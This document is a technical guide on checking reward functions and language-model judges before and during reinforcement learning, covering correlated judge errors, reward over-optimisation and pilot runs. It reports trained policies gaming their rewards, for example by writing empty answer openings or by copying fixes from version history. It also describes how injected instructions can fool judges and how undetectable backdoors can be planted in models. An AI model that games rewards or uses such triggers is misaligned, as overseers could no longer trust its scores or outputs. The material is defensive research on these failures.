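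The buyer can also have a model write difficult test outputs. For the insurance grader, the model could take a correct summary and swap the two drivers' roles, or put the correct date in an unusual format. The buyer knows the right verdict in advance because they specified the change. It makes sense to use one model to write the outputs and another to judge them, since a model is unlikely to write a mistake that it wouldn't detect.

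Finally, a judge can review rollouts that earned a high reward. The same audit did this in stages for 1,344 passing patches from a public coding leaderboard. When run beside the reference fix, 542 of them behaved differently on a stated requirement. Two models reviewed these independently, and both marked the same 47 as wrong. A stricter model review confirmed that 12 were wrong, found 20 harmless and left 15 unsettled. All 12 then failed a new test that the reference fix passed. A similar audit of 400 rewarded rollouts from an open training set cost $2.51, far less than an hour of an expert's time. No person labelled these cases, though, so the audits may have missed wrong patches that every model accepted.

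### Shared blind spots

Suppose the supplier's function scores 10,000 outputs and gets 500 (5 percent) wrong, and people correctly settle every disagreement between the function and the judge. If the judge's errors are independent of the function's and it misses a fifth of the 500 mistakes, 100 remain, or 1 percent of all outputs. If the judge shares the function's blind spots and misses three fifths, 300 remain, or 3 percent.

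The second case looks better to the buyer, because the judge disputes only 200 of the function's mistakes, compared with 400 in the first. To tell the two cases apart, people have to check some outputs on which the function and the judge agree. In a random sample of 300 such outputs, they would expect to find about three mistakes in the first case and nine in the second.

Three fifths is a realistic figure if the supplier's grader is itself a strong language model. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in 400 pairs. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two judges each have an error rate *p* and their errors have a correlation ρ, the chance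 that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is

p + ρ(1 − p) = 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92 ≈ 0.60

A much weaker judge can catch more of these errors. Hossain and colleagues also tested five small open-weight models, which were right only about 66 percent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.07 with those of the frontier models. By a similar calculation, one of the small models would miss about 45 percent of a frontier judge's errors instead of 60 percent. But it would dispute about a third of the frontier judge's correct verdicts, all of which people would have to read.

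Adding more judges helps less than it seems. With *n* judges and an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For a panel of ten open-weight judges with a correlation of 0.206, this comes to about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about 2.2. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time.

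Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed and counted the majority label as correct, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority opinions. Kohli's choice of items can't explain the results of Hossain and colleagues, but those results come from preference data, where labels can also be debatable.

It isn't clear whether choosing a judge from another developer helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, shared more errors. But in the tests by Hossain and colleagues, frontier judges from different providers shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did with one another. More accurate models also tend to make more similar mistakes, according to both *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025).

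A supplier's function written in ordinary code probably shares fewer blind spots with a language-model judge, but both will make the same mistake if they rely on the same wrong reference answer. For at least some tasks, the judge should therefore work out the answer without seeing the reference.

### When most flags are false

Suppose a platform receives 1,000 reward functions and 100 of them are defective. A judge flags 80 of the defective ones and 90 of the 900 sound ones. This judge catches 80 percent of the defects and clears 90 percent of the sound functions, which sounds good. Yet only 80 of its 170 flags are right, or 47 percent. The same judge would do much worse for a platform whose suppliers were more careful:

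| Defective functions per 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 240 | 70 | 77% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

In the last row, if a reviewer opened five flags at random, all five would be false alarms about two thirds of the time. The reviewer may well start to dismiss flags without reading them properly, and reviewers at Anthropic have dismissed true alarms.

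Real judges can be this imprecise. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) used several known attacks to seek harmful answers from four open models, then collected 6,642 answers that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. People considered only 1,437 (22 percent) of them harmful.

The judge's flags are more reliable if it must support them with evidence that a program can check. In the example with 100 defective functions, suppose the judge must attach an output that gets an undeserved score, and the platform runs the reward function on that output before showing the flag to anyone. If this removes 81 of the 90 false flags and 16 of the 80 correct ones, 64 of the remaining 73 flags are right, or 88 percent. But the platform now misses 36 defective functions instead of 20. It could keep the flags without evidence in a second queue and have people read a sample of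 them.

### How accurate judges are

The published accuracy of generative judges ranges from about 96 percent to little better than guessing, mainly because the tests differ so much in difficulty. Judges do well when they only have to compare an answer with a reference. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 94 to 96 percent on a public test of this kind, while a rule-based checker scored 67 percent. On a harder version, the models scored 84 to 89 percent and the checker 76 percent.

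A judge that does well on one test may not do well on another. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench, which compares verdicts with people's preferences between chat answers, but second from last on JudgeBench, which tests correctness. Some tests are also easier than they appear. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that methods with no access to the quality being judged could reproduce 55 to 67 percent of the labels in five public test sets.

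Norman and colleagues also warn that raw agreement overstates a judge's ability. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 85 percent of the time, but its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it, because 85 percent agreement on three equally common labels would give a kappa of about 0.78. The percentage leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, which probably accounts for much of the difference. A buyer should calculate both figures on the same cases.

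Deliberately hidden harm is much harder to find. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* cites a test in which a judge recognised malicious patches with 55.4 percent accuracy. Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported that test in *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*. They rewrote bug reports so that a coding agent would fix the bug but also add a security hole. Four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then read each patch together with the results of an automatic scan for dangerous code. The judges averaged 55.4 percent on a new, harder set of attacks and 74.9 percent on an older set. The scanners alone scored 39.4 and 58.3 percent.

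Trad and colleagues describe 55.4 percent as slightly better than a coin flip, but a judge that flagged every patch would probably have scored higher, because the attack had planted a hole in 75 to 82 percent of attempts. Their figures suggest that the judges mostly failed by missing malicious patches rather than by flagging clean ones. A buyer who has a judge read a supplier's grader for hidden flaws should expect a similar weakness.

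Giving the judge more information improved its accuracy. When Trad and colleagues combined verdicts on the bug report and the patch, average accuracy on the harder set rose to 65.9 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 75.8 percent on that set and 98.1 percent on the older set of attacks, so a buyer who tested it only on the older set would have overestimated its accuracy on the harder one.

Schwinn and colleagues found similarly poor results for harmful text. They gave four other safety judges a balanced sample of the answers that StrongREJECT had flagged. The judges' average accuracy was close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. On several kinds of request, they were consistently wrong while agreeing almost unanimously. On cases that every other judge got wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17 percent.

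This doesn't show that judges are near chance on ordinary outputs, because the sample contained only answers that one judge had already flagged, which excluded the obvious refusals that any judge would get right. The four judges were also older, specialised models, not current frontier models. But training also selects a policy's outputs by a grader's approval, so the buyer should test the judge on high-scoring outputs as well as typical ones.

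### Outputs that mislead the judge

Some judges reward answers with no content. Zhao and colleagues discovered this when a training run collapsed. The policy had begun to write only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and its judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting them as correct.

They then tested ten such strings, including a blank space and a colon, on questions from five test sets. Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 66.8 percent of the time on average, although it had been right on 94.3 percent of the ordinary answers in the public test. GPT-4o accepted them 14.6 percent of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4 percent. But on one set of competition mathematics problems, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space 57.7 percent of the time.

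Asking the judge for written reasoning and taking a vote over five samples wasn't a reliable fix, because it lowered the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9 percent but raised it for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6 to 40.4 percent. Hiding the question from the judge worked better on mathematics, where comparing the answer with the reference is often enough. On school problems, this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 87.6 percent to zero.

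Zhao and colleagues also retrained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 extra examples of empty openings, all labelled as incorrect answers. It accepted the ten strings only 0.1 percent of the time, and its verdicts still matched people's as well as GPT-4o's did. Newer judges may resist these strings too, but training could still lead a policy to others. Any buyer can test a judge with a blank answer and a few empty openings in a couple of minutes.

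An output can also contain instructions addressed to the judge, such as a claim that a senior reviewer has already approved it. A policy might learn to write these instructions, or they could reach the judge through a web page the agent visited or a comment in the supplier's code. Schwinn and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues that tested 15 kinds of attack on judges. Some attacks could make a judge call every harmful output safe, and the defences helped only partly.

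The buyer can remove comments from code before the judge reads it, but names and text strings can also carry instructions to the judge. The buyer should also add such an instruction to some known bad outputs and check that the verdict stays the same.

Judges may also favour their own writing. A 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, cited by Norman and colleagues, found that language models recognise and favour their own text. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* warns that judges may also favour text from similar models, and that the problem could grow as models become more alike.

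The main danger with a second judge is that it accepts the policy's mistakes and so fails to flag false rewards. If the policy and the judge come from the same model family, the buyer should collect wrong outputs from several families and check whether the judge accepts those from its own family more often.

### Validating the judge

The judge needs the same kind of test set as the supplier's function, with human verdicts on outputs from the buyer's own policy. Norman and colleagues propose a minimum procedure for judges that compare two answers:

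1. Report agreement corrected for chance.
2. Show each pair in both orders and measure how far the judge's preference for the first position departs from one half.
3. Repeat the test at least three times.
4. Use at least two test sets, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If the judge repeats itself more than 95 percent of the time, confirm that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable.

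The last step is needed because a biased judge can be very consistent. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability score in the study, 0.992, but its position bias was 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash similarly scored 0.988 for repeatability and 0.125 for position bias. If a judge scores one output at a time, order doesn't matter, so the buyer can instead test whether changes in wording or format affect its scores.

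Recording the judge's intermediate decisions makes its mistakes easier to find. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026), a language model answered fixed questions about a request and a response, such as whether the request asks for actionable steps. Eight written rules then turned the answers into a verdict. Anyone can recompute the verdict from the stored answers without calling the model again, and can see which answer led to it. If the model misread the request, however, recomputing will produce the same wrong verdict.

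The buyer should also look at the cases where the judge gives no usable verdict. In a check on 200 requests, Lyu and Rahmani's model produced valid answers for 192. The eight failures were all harmful requests about self-harm. Reporting accuracy on only the valid answers would have left out some of the most important cases.

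## Why good test results do not bound what training will do

Suppose a hospital wants to train an agent to draft discharge letters, and a supplier offers a reward model that scored a large, representative set of letters almost perfectly. There is a tempting argument for going ahead:

1. The reward model is accurate on representative letters.
2. Training only raises the reward model's score.
3. So training will produce better letters.

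The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true. The reward model is accurate on the letters in the test set, but the hospital will use the letters that the agent writes after training. Training changes which letters the agent writes by favouring whatever scores highest, including letters that score highest by mistake.

Suppose that before training, 10 percent of an agent's letters are good and worth 5 points, and nearly all the rest are adequate and worth 3. One letter in 10,000 is an empty template with every box ticked, which is worth nothing but gets 10 points from the reward model. The reward model scores every other letter exactly right, so its average error is 0.0001 × 10 = 0.001 points, and its scores correlate with true quality at 0.986. A test on 300 letters would have a 97 percent chance of missing the template, but the policy that maximises the score would write nothing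 else.

Trainers usually measure how far a policy has drifted from its starting point with the KL divergence, which grows as the new policy's output probabilities depart from the old ones. If the penalty for drifting has weight λ, the best policy multiplies each letter's starting probability by exp(score/λ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For the hospital, this gives:

| Penalty weight λ | Average score | True quality | Share of empty templates |
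|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.20 | 3.20 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 3.48 | 3.45 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 4.28 | 3.66 | 6% |
| 0.7 | 6.90 | 2.35 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 9.73 | 0.24 | 95% |
| No penalty | 10.00 | 0.00 | 100% |

A strong enough penalty helps. At a weight of 1, the letters are better on average than before training, although about one in 16 is an empty template. But the average score rises all the way down the table, so the hospital can't use it to choose the weight and would have to measure the true quality of the letters some other way.

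### When a small error is small enough

Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) proved general results of this kind in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure regret on a scale from 0 for the best achievable policy to 1 for the worst. They call a data distribution safe, for a chosen error ε and a chosen regret L, if the following holds for every possible reward model and every policy that maximises its score:

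average error on the data ≤ ε ⟹ regret < L

The data are unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and its outputs have a total probability below ε in the data. This is because a reward function can match the true reward everywhere except on that policy's outputs, which it scores above everything else. The data rarely contain those outputs, so the function's average error on the data is small, but the bad policy gets the highest score.

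Their example is a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Its reward model may have learned to penalise harmful answers in ordinary English, but its training data almost certainly included none with a cat emoji in place of every space. The model could score such answers highly and its average error would hardly change.

In some cases no dataset is safe. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies and no two of them share any outputs, at least one must be rare enough in the data to cause the problem. With ε at 0.01, 100 such policies are enough. Fluri and colleagues argue that this condition is plausible because a chatbot can phrase a harmful answer in many styles.

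Low error does suffice if the data give every possible output some probability and the error is small enough. For a task with a single step and a single prompt, their condition reduces to

ε < (probability of the rarest output) × L / √2

where ε is a share of the range of the true reward. To guarantee the hospital a regret below 0.1, the average error would have to be below 0.000035 points, which is 28 times smaller than it is. They also show that nobody can improve this bound by more than a factor of √2.

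The hospital has only three kinds of letter, but a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-token answers. At least one of those answers has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or less, and no test could show that the error is small enough for a probability that low.

Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point gives a weaker guarantee. If the data cover every output and the error is small enough, the trained policy will have less regret than the starting policy, unless the starting policy was already the best one under the penalty. But for any fixed error and penalty weight, the data are still unsafe if the worst policy's outputs are rare enough in them.

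Fluri and colleagues proved a similar result for the usual way of training on human preferences, in which people compare answers from the starting policy and a KL penalty keeps the new policy close to it. The guarantee fails if every prompt has at least one bad answer that the starting policy is sufficiently unlikely to write. They expect real language models to meet this condition, because these models give most of their probability to a tiny fraction of the possible answers.

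Accuracy on pairs is an especially weak safeguard here because it does not measure how much a reward model overrates an answer. The empty template would appear in about 0.02 percent of pairs, so misranking it would lower accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points, whether the reward model overrates it by 10 points or by 100. If the reward model overrates it by 100 points, the hospital would get almost nothing but templates, even with a penalty weight of 2.

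### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Fluri and colleagues ask how small an error must be. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask for something stricter, a reward function that is safe however far training goes. They call the reward used in training the proxy. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

true reward of π < true reward of π′

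proxy reward of π > proxy reward of π′

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward. The proxy reward can still be tied where the true reward differs.

In one of the paper's examples, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot doesn't choose rooms at random. It ignores the kitchen, but it never ranks a worse choice above a better one. A proxy that gives points only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. The rooms' values to the owner also matter. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy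 is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this exception no longer holds once policies can act at random. Suppose outcomes A, B and C have true rewards of 10, 6 and 0, and proxy rewards of 10, 4 and 0. Both rewards rank the outcomes in the same order. But a policy that produces A or C with equal probability averages 5 on both, which is below B's true reward of 6 and above its proxy reward of 4.

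Whenever there is such a gap, the two reward functions rank B and some mixture in opposite orders. There are no gaps only if every policy, including B, has the same relative position on both scales, and then the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The only other way to avoid opposite rankings is for one of the reward functions to be constant, which makes it useless for training. Considering only policies with nearly the best proxy reward, or only nearly deterministic policies, doesn't help, because those sets still contain enough mixtures for opposite rankings to occur.

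A finite set of policies can be an exception because it may contain no mixture that falls in the gap. For any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently, some unhackable proxy is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. For example, a proxy might never rank a worse checkpoint above a better one among 20 saved checkpoints. But the buyer would need to know the checkpoints' true quality to confirm this, and a language model in training is not limited to 20 policies.

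A hackable proxy may do little harm. In the coin example, the loss from using one is at most 1 point, and Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more practical definition. It requires a proxy that correlates with the true reward on a base policy's behaviour, and it counts training as reward hacking only if the trained policy earns less true reward than the base policy. By this definition, the hospital's run with a penalty weight of 0.5 is reward hacking, and the run with a weight of 1 is not.

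### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

If a buyer has a reward function it trusts, it can compare the supplier's reward function against it without training an agent. Comparing the raw reward values doesn't work, because many differences have no effect on behaviour. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. So does giving a coding agent 0.5 when it finds the bug and taking the 0.5 back when the attempt ends, an example of potential shaping.

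Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores these differences. It first adjusts each reward using the average rewards from the situations before and after the action, which cancels any shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two sets of adjusted rewards over a chosen sample of behaviour:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

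The correlation ignores scale, so doubling every reward doesn't change it. The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues proved an upper bound on the regret that is proportional to K times the distance. K is the largest ratio between how often a best policy under either reward function makes a transition and how often that transition appears in the sample.

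In the discharge letter example, the correlation of 0.986 on the starting policy's letters gives a distance of only 0.08. But a policy that maximises the score writes the template 10,000 times as often as the starting policy does, so K is at least 10,000 and the bound is useless. If the sample gives the three kinds of letter equal weight, the correlation drops to −0.77 and the distance rises to 0.94. EPIC can therefore expose the fault, but only if someone adds the template to the sample.

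*STARC* (Skalse, Farnik et al., 2023) introduces a family of distances between reward functions with a stronger guarantee. The method also removes differences in how a reward depends on the result of an action, if the average over the possible results stays the same. It then divides each reward function by its size and measures how far apart they are. The distance is 0 exactly when both reward functions rank all policies in the same order. It also bounds worst-case regret from above and below, so worst-case regret is low if and only if the distance is small.

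In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with regret, and a similar version of STARC had 0.856. The distance is harder to estimate in larger environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, two reward functions that differed only by shaping should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimate for a reward function and its exact opposite was 1.71, so the ranking was sensible even though the values were wrong.

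Both methods need a trusted reward function, but Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison with the true reward is rarely possible outside benchmarks. A hospital that had a trusted reward function would train on it, unless it was too expensive to run, as doctors' verdicts would be. Gleave and colleagues reasonably suggest comparing reward models built by different methods and putting more trust in the largest group that agrees. But reward models with the same blind spot will also agree. The distances may be more useful for checking how much a supplier's new version differs from one the buyer already knows well.

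### Triggers that no efficient test can find

A buyer might find an accidental fault like the empty template by luck or by searching for exploits, but a dishonest supplier can plant a fault that no search will find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed how to do this with digital signatures. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.

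The supplier adds a signature check to an ordinary model, so that the altered model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the altered model returns whatever the supplier chose. Otherwise it returns what the original would. In a discharge letter, the signature could look like a long reference number. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient tester without the secret key can find even one input on which the two models differ, so running 300 million test cases instead of 300 would not help. Someone who sees a few signed inputs still can't produce a new one.

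Goldwasser and colleagues proved this result for classifiers, which sort inputs into classes, although the same check could presumably change a reward model's score. The result also concerns testers who only try inputs. Their stronger result, that even a tester with all the weights and training data can't detect the trigger, covers only certain simple networks with one hidden layer. In that case, the supplier follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses.

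The policy can't forge signatures either, so it won't find the trigger by trial and error. To exploit the trigger during training, the supplier has to get signed text into the reward model's inputs. The risk is therefore greatest when one supplier provides both the reward model and the training tasks.

Reading the source code helps if the check is in the code. The signature construction does not hide the check from a reader, and few graders have a good reason to verify signatures. But a supplier can instead build the check into a neural network's weights, and then the code that loads the network will look normal.

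Further training on the buyer's own data may not remove the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can modify a neural network so that its outputs stay the same but ordinary gradient descent no longer changes its weights. Training a new reward model from scratch removes a trigger in the old weights. The buyer should generate its own random numbers for that training, and it still needs to trust the preference data, which may contain another trigger.

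The buyer can also filter inputs while the reward model is in use, by scoring several slightly altered copies of each input and averaging the scores. This blocks triggers that depend on changes smaller than the alterations, but a supplier who expects it can design a larger trigger that survives.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found that a trigger can sometimes be removed without being detected. One example is a program that adds numbers but gets some inputs wrong. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u and has the program add x + u and y − u, then repeats this with other values of u and takes the most common answer. A supplier who has corrupted one sum can't predict which sums the program will receive. This works because addition has a simple structure. Their methods for learned models need the right answers to follow a simple mathematical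 pattern, such as a nearly linear function, and nobody has shown that the quality of a discharge letter does.

### Measured over-optimisation

The theorems show what can happen, and experiments give some idea of how often it does. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements. Human judgements were too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies on the smaller models' scores.

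Those scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the large model's score closely followed

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). A trainer can't calculate this from an ordinary test set, because estimating α and β requires optimising against the reward model and measuring true quality along the way. The KL penalty worked like stopping early. It didn't produce better answers at the same distance from the starting policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

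How far training can safely go depends on how much data the supplier used. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a rule for the achievable gain in true quality:

gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

Once the allowed KL divergence K exceeds roughly log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, further optimisation brings no more true improvement and may do harm. The achievable gain grows only with the square root of log M, so doubling it means raising M to its fourth power, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. This rule fitted experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons well, but a formula using log M without the square root fitted almost as well. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, so the exact limit may differ in real reinforcement learning. A buyer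 still has good reason to ask how many comparisons the supplier used.

Razin and colleagues saw the same pattern with learned reward models in 2025, and more recent measurements show it with rubrics. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini applying the rubrics. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy on a separate medical benchmark. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave climbed to 72 percent. In science, the score Claude gave fell 21.5 points from its peak.

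One judge always being too strict can't explain this, because its score would still rise with the other judge's. Making the reward less predictable, by randomly leaving out about half the criteria at each step, reduced the fall in science to 16.4 points but didn't prevent it.

*MetaRubric* (2026) reports a similar divergence on medical questions. The training reward rose while the answers met less of the rubric according to three stronger judges, and the training judge kept crediting answers for content they left out. In creative writing, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) found that the reward under a fixed rubric rose almost to its maximum, but the trained model did not consistently improve on the base model.

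Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to testing the hospital's argument, because they measured the graders' errors both before and during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and compared the verdicts with those of three frontier models:

| Wrongly credited criteria | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
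|---|---|---|
| Medical, before training (share of all criteria) | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Medical, during training (share of newly credited criteria) | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, before training (share of all criteria) | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Science, during training (share of newly credited criteria) | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The figures before and during training aren't directly comparable, because they are shares of different things, but the rise during the weak grader's runs is clear. By the end of its medical run, all three frontier models marked as unsatisfied about two thirds of the criteria that the weak grader had newly marked as satisfied. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with this grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger grader was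 still improving at the end of its run.

Even the stronger grader could only apply the rubric it was given. Frontier models preferred the trained policy's answers when using the rubric, but the base model's when judging without it. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubrics mostly rewarded, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A test of whether the grader applied the rubric correctly would not have revealed these declines.

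### Is ordinary training milder?

A supplier could fairly reply that the theorems describe worst cases, as Fluri and colleagues acknowledge. They call a dataset unsafe if it allows even one bad reward model, however unlikely anyone is to end up with that model, and deep learning often does better than its worst case.

Ordinary training can also exploit a fault only after the policy has produced an output that triggers it. Even a small run of 20,480 attempts would probably produce the hospital's empty template. But if the template had a starting probability of one in a billion, the run would almost certainly never produce it, or reach the policy that maximises the score. Faults that the policy can approach gradually are more dangerous. If longer letters score slightly higher, for example, training rewards each small increase in length, and the policy can end up writing letters that it would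 never have written at the start.

The measurements partly support the supplier. The stronger grader's errors did not grow during training, and in Zhang's coding experiment false rewards stayed at about 15 percent of all rewards. The test before training also correctly identified the better of the two rubric graders. Two graders are too few to establish a rule, but a buyer choosing between reward functions should consider such test results.

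This reassurance may not hold for more capable agents. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, pursuing a fixed and imperfect objective leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. The experiments so far don't show the problem worsening with model size. Gao and colleagues found about the same over-optimisation with policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that wrong credits under the weak grader grew by about 25 percentage points whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. But these models are all small by current standards, and they wrote single answers instead of acting in an environment.

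The worst reward model that could pass a given test may rarely arise by chance, but a dishonest supplier can build one deliberately and provide the tasks that trigger its failures. With an honest supplier, a good test result makes a bad outcome less likely, but it doesn't limit how bad the outcome could be. The trainer can limit the damage only by restricting how far the policy moves during training, or by measuring output quality during the run with something other than the reward.

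## Trial runs, monitoring and renewed approval

No test before training can establish how a policy will behave after thousands of updates, so a trainer should treat its approval of a reward function as provisional. A short trial run can reveal some problems while using little compute. The trainer also has to keep checking for problems during the full run and review the function again whenever it changes.

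### The pilot run

Suppose an accounting firm buys an environment in which an agent matches invoices to payments. Before the full run of 500 updates, the firm makes a pilot run of 50. At the start, halfway through and at the end, the agent attempts a set of tasks that the firm keeps out of training. The supplied reward function scores the attempts, and accountants who can't see the scores check 100 of those that passed. The results might look like this:

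| Updates | Attempts that pass | Passing attempts that accountants reject | Attempts that are really correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 5 of 100 | 38% |
| 25 | 55% | 6 of 100 | 52% |
| 50 | 70% | 24 of 100 | 53% |

The last column ignores correct attempts that the grader marks as failures. In the second half of the pilot, the pass rate rises by 15 points, but the agent gets only about one point better at the job. The jump from 6 to 24 rejections is too large to be chance, so the firm should stop and find out what the rejected attempts have in common. It should choose its stopping rule before the pilot, because a team that sees its pass rate rising will be tempted to explain the rejections away.

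The firm should also read the highest-scoring rollouts in full, since the finished work may look fine even when the agent cheated. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that its model copied solutions left in its environments during early training and evaluation runs. On one task from the web framework Django, the model looked up the fix in the version history and made the same change. In another environment, it copied a finished implementation from a folder of build files. The developers removed these copies and protected the test files. *What Broke & Why* recommends saving every rollout in full, with the score for each part of the reward, so that a trainer who later learns of an exploit can search old runs for it.

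The firm can't replace the accountants by studying its training curves more closely. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that what a trainer observes during training is in general not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers. The training record contains a 1 for every answer the verifier accepts, whether the answer is right or wrong.

A pilot can also be too short. In studies surveyed by Gupta and Joshi, policies took between 68 and 478 updates to exploit biases that researchers had planted in a judge, and a logic checker's scores began to diverge from true quality at around update 250. A pilot of 50 updates would have missed both problems.

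A trial run can also differ too much from the full run. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied 325 training runs on programming tasks with known loopholes, and recorded when at least half of the rollouts were cheating. Policies that cheated more at the start didn't necessarily reach that point sooner. Using more rollouts per task made them reach it sooner, so a firm that saves money by using fewer rollouts in its trial run may not see the exploit until the full run.

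The exploit's onset varied even between identical runs. Five real runs of a training recipe predicted the typical onset in five others with an average error of 23.5 percent. A simulator that Deng and colleagues fitted to runs of a much smaller model had an error of 11.3 percent. But fitting it requires past runs in which somebody could already detect the exploit, so a buyer can't use it to predict an unknown one.

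### When useless rewards raise the score

A public benchmark is a poor substitute for the accountants. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward and measured the gain on the MATH-500 problems:

| What the reward paid for | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
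| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin flip) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

A coin flip carries no information about which answers are right, but a buyer who judged it by this benchmark would have concluded that it was a good reward function.

The gains depended heavily on the model and the test. Llama and OLMo models, from other developers, mostly gained little from the useless rewards or got worse. AIME 2025 is a set of competition problems written after the models' training data was collected. On this test, rewarding correct answers worked clearly better than the other rewards, which changed the Qwen model's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

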